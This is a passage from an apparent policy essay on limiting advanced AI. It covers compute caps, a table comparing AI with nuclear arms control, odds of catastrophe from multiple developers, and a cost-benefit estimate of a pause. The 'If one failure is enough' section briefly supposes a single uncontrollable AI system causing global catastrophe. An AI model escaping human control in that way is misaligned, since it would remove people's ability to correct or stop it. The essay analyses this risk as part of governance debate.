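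Aguirre notes that a chip's speed can vary tenfold depending on the precision of its arithmetic, so a cap on compute would have to specify which operations count. Improving an existing model also takes much less compute than training a new one. The regulator would have to count the compute that went into the original model, or developers could stay under the cap by training in stages.

The difficulty of defining AI is a good argument against banning AI as a whole, but a weaker one against narrower limits. Few people propose a total ban. Governments banned chemical weapons without banning chemistry, and phased out CFCs without banning refrigerators. They had to revise the CFC rules several times, and they would probably have to revise a limit on compute much more often.

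### How AI compares with earlier cases

Earlier cases suggested six conditions that should make containment easier. The answers for AI depend on whether a restriction covers models that people already use or more capable ones that nobody has built. As with the earlier scores, these are judgements:

| Condition | Today's models | More capable models not yet built | Nuclear weapons in 1968 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
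| Chokepoint | Partly | Yes, for now | Yes |
| Visible violations | No | Partly | Partly |
| Available substitute | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Gains no single actor can capture | No | No | No |
| No rival outside | No | No | No |
| Before wide use | No | Yes | Yes |

Advanced AI has a partial substitute, in Aguirre's view, because people could get nearly all the benefits they really want from narrower systems and from general ones no more capable than those of 2024. Mechanize disagrees because it expects systems that replace workers entirely to be far more competitive than tools that assist them. Nobody yet knows who is right, but if Mechanize is, holding back will mean giving up more as the forbidden systems become possible.

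Future AI gets almost the same scores as nuclear weapons, but the table leaves out important differences. Private companies don't earn large profits from each new bomb, and a government that had the bomb could not give copies to millions of people overnight. They fit Maas's caveat in Verfassungsblog that AI lacks several features that contributed to past restraint. The similar scores are a reason to study how states limited the bomb, but not to expect the same result.

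### If one failure is enough

Restrictions on nuclear weapons were a success but still left nine countries armed, and that degree of success might not be enough for AI if a single uncontrollable system could cause a global catastrophe. Suppose ten states or companies could each build such a system, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none of them builds one in 20 years is about 13 percent (0.99²⁰⁰).

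This is a serious objection to relying on restrictions alone, but not to having them. The same ten developers would be more likely to cause the catastrophe if nobody restricted them. A restriction that fails after ten years can still help if people use that time to learn how to make such systems safe.

Restrictions also have drawbacks even when they work. Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation could bring medical cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people. Grace also responds to people who think advanced AI would help prevent other global catastrophes, or who fear that a delay would deprive people now alive of their chance to benefit.

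About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. By a rough calculation, even if AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, delaying it by one year would save more lives on average than it lost, provided the delay lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A 20-year halt would have to lower the risk by about 15 points, which is impossible if the risk is only 5 to 10 percent. A short pause is therefore much easier to justify than a long one, assuming that AI would end all death and counting only people now alive. A longer pause could also be worthwhile if AI would prevent fewer deaths, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay.
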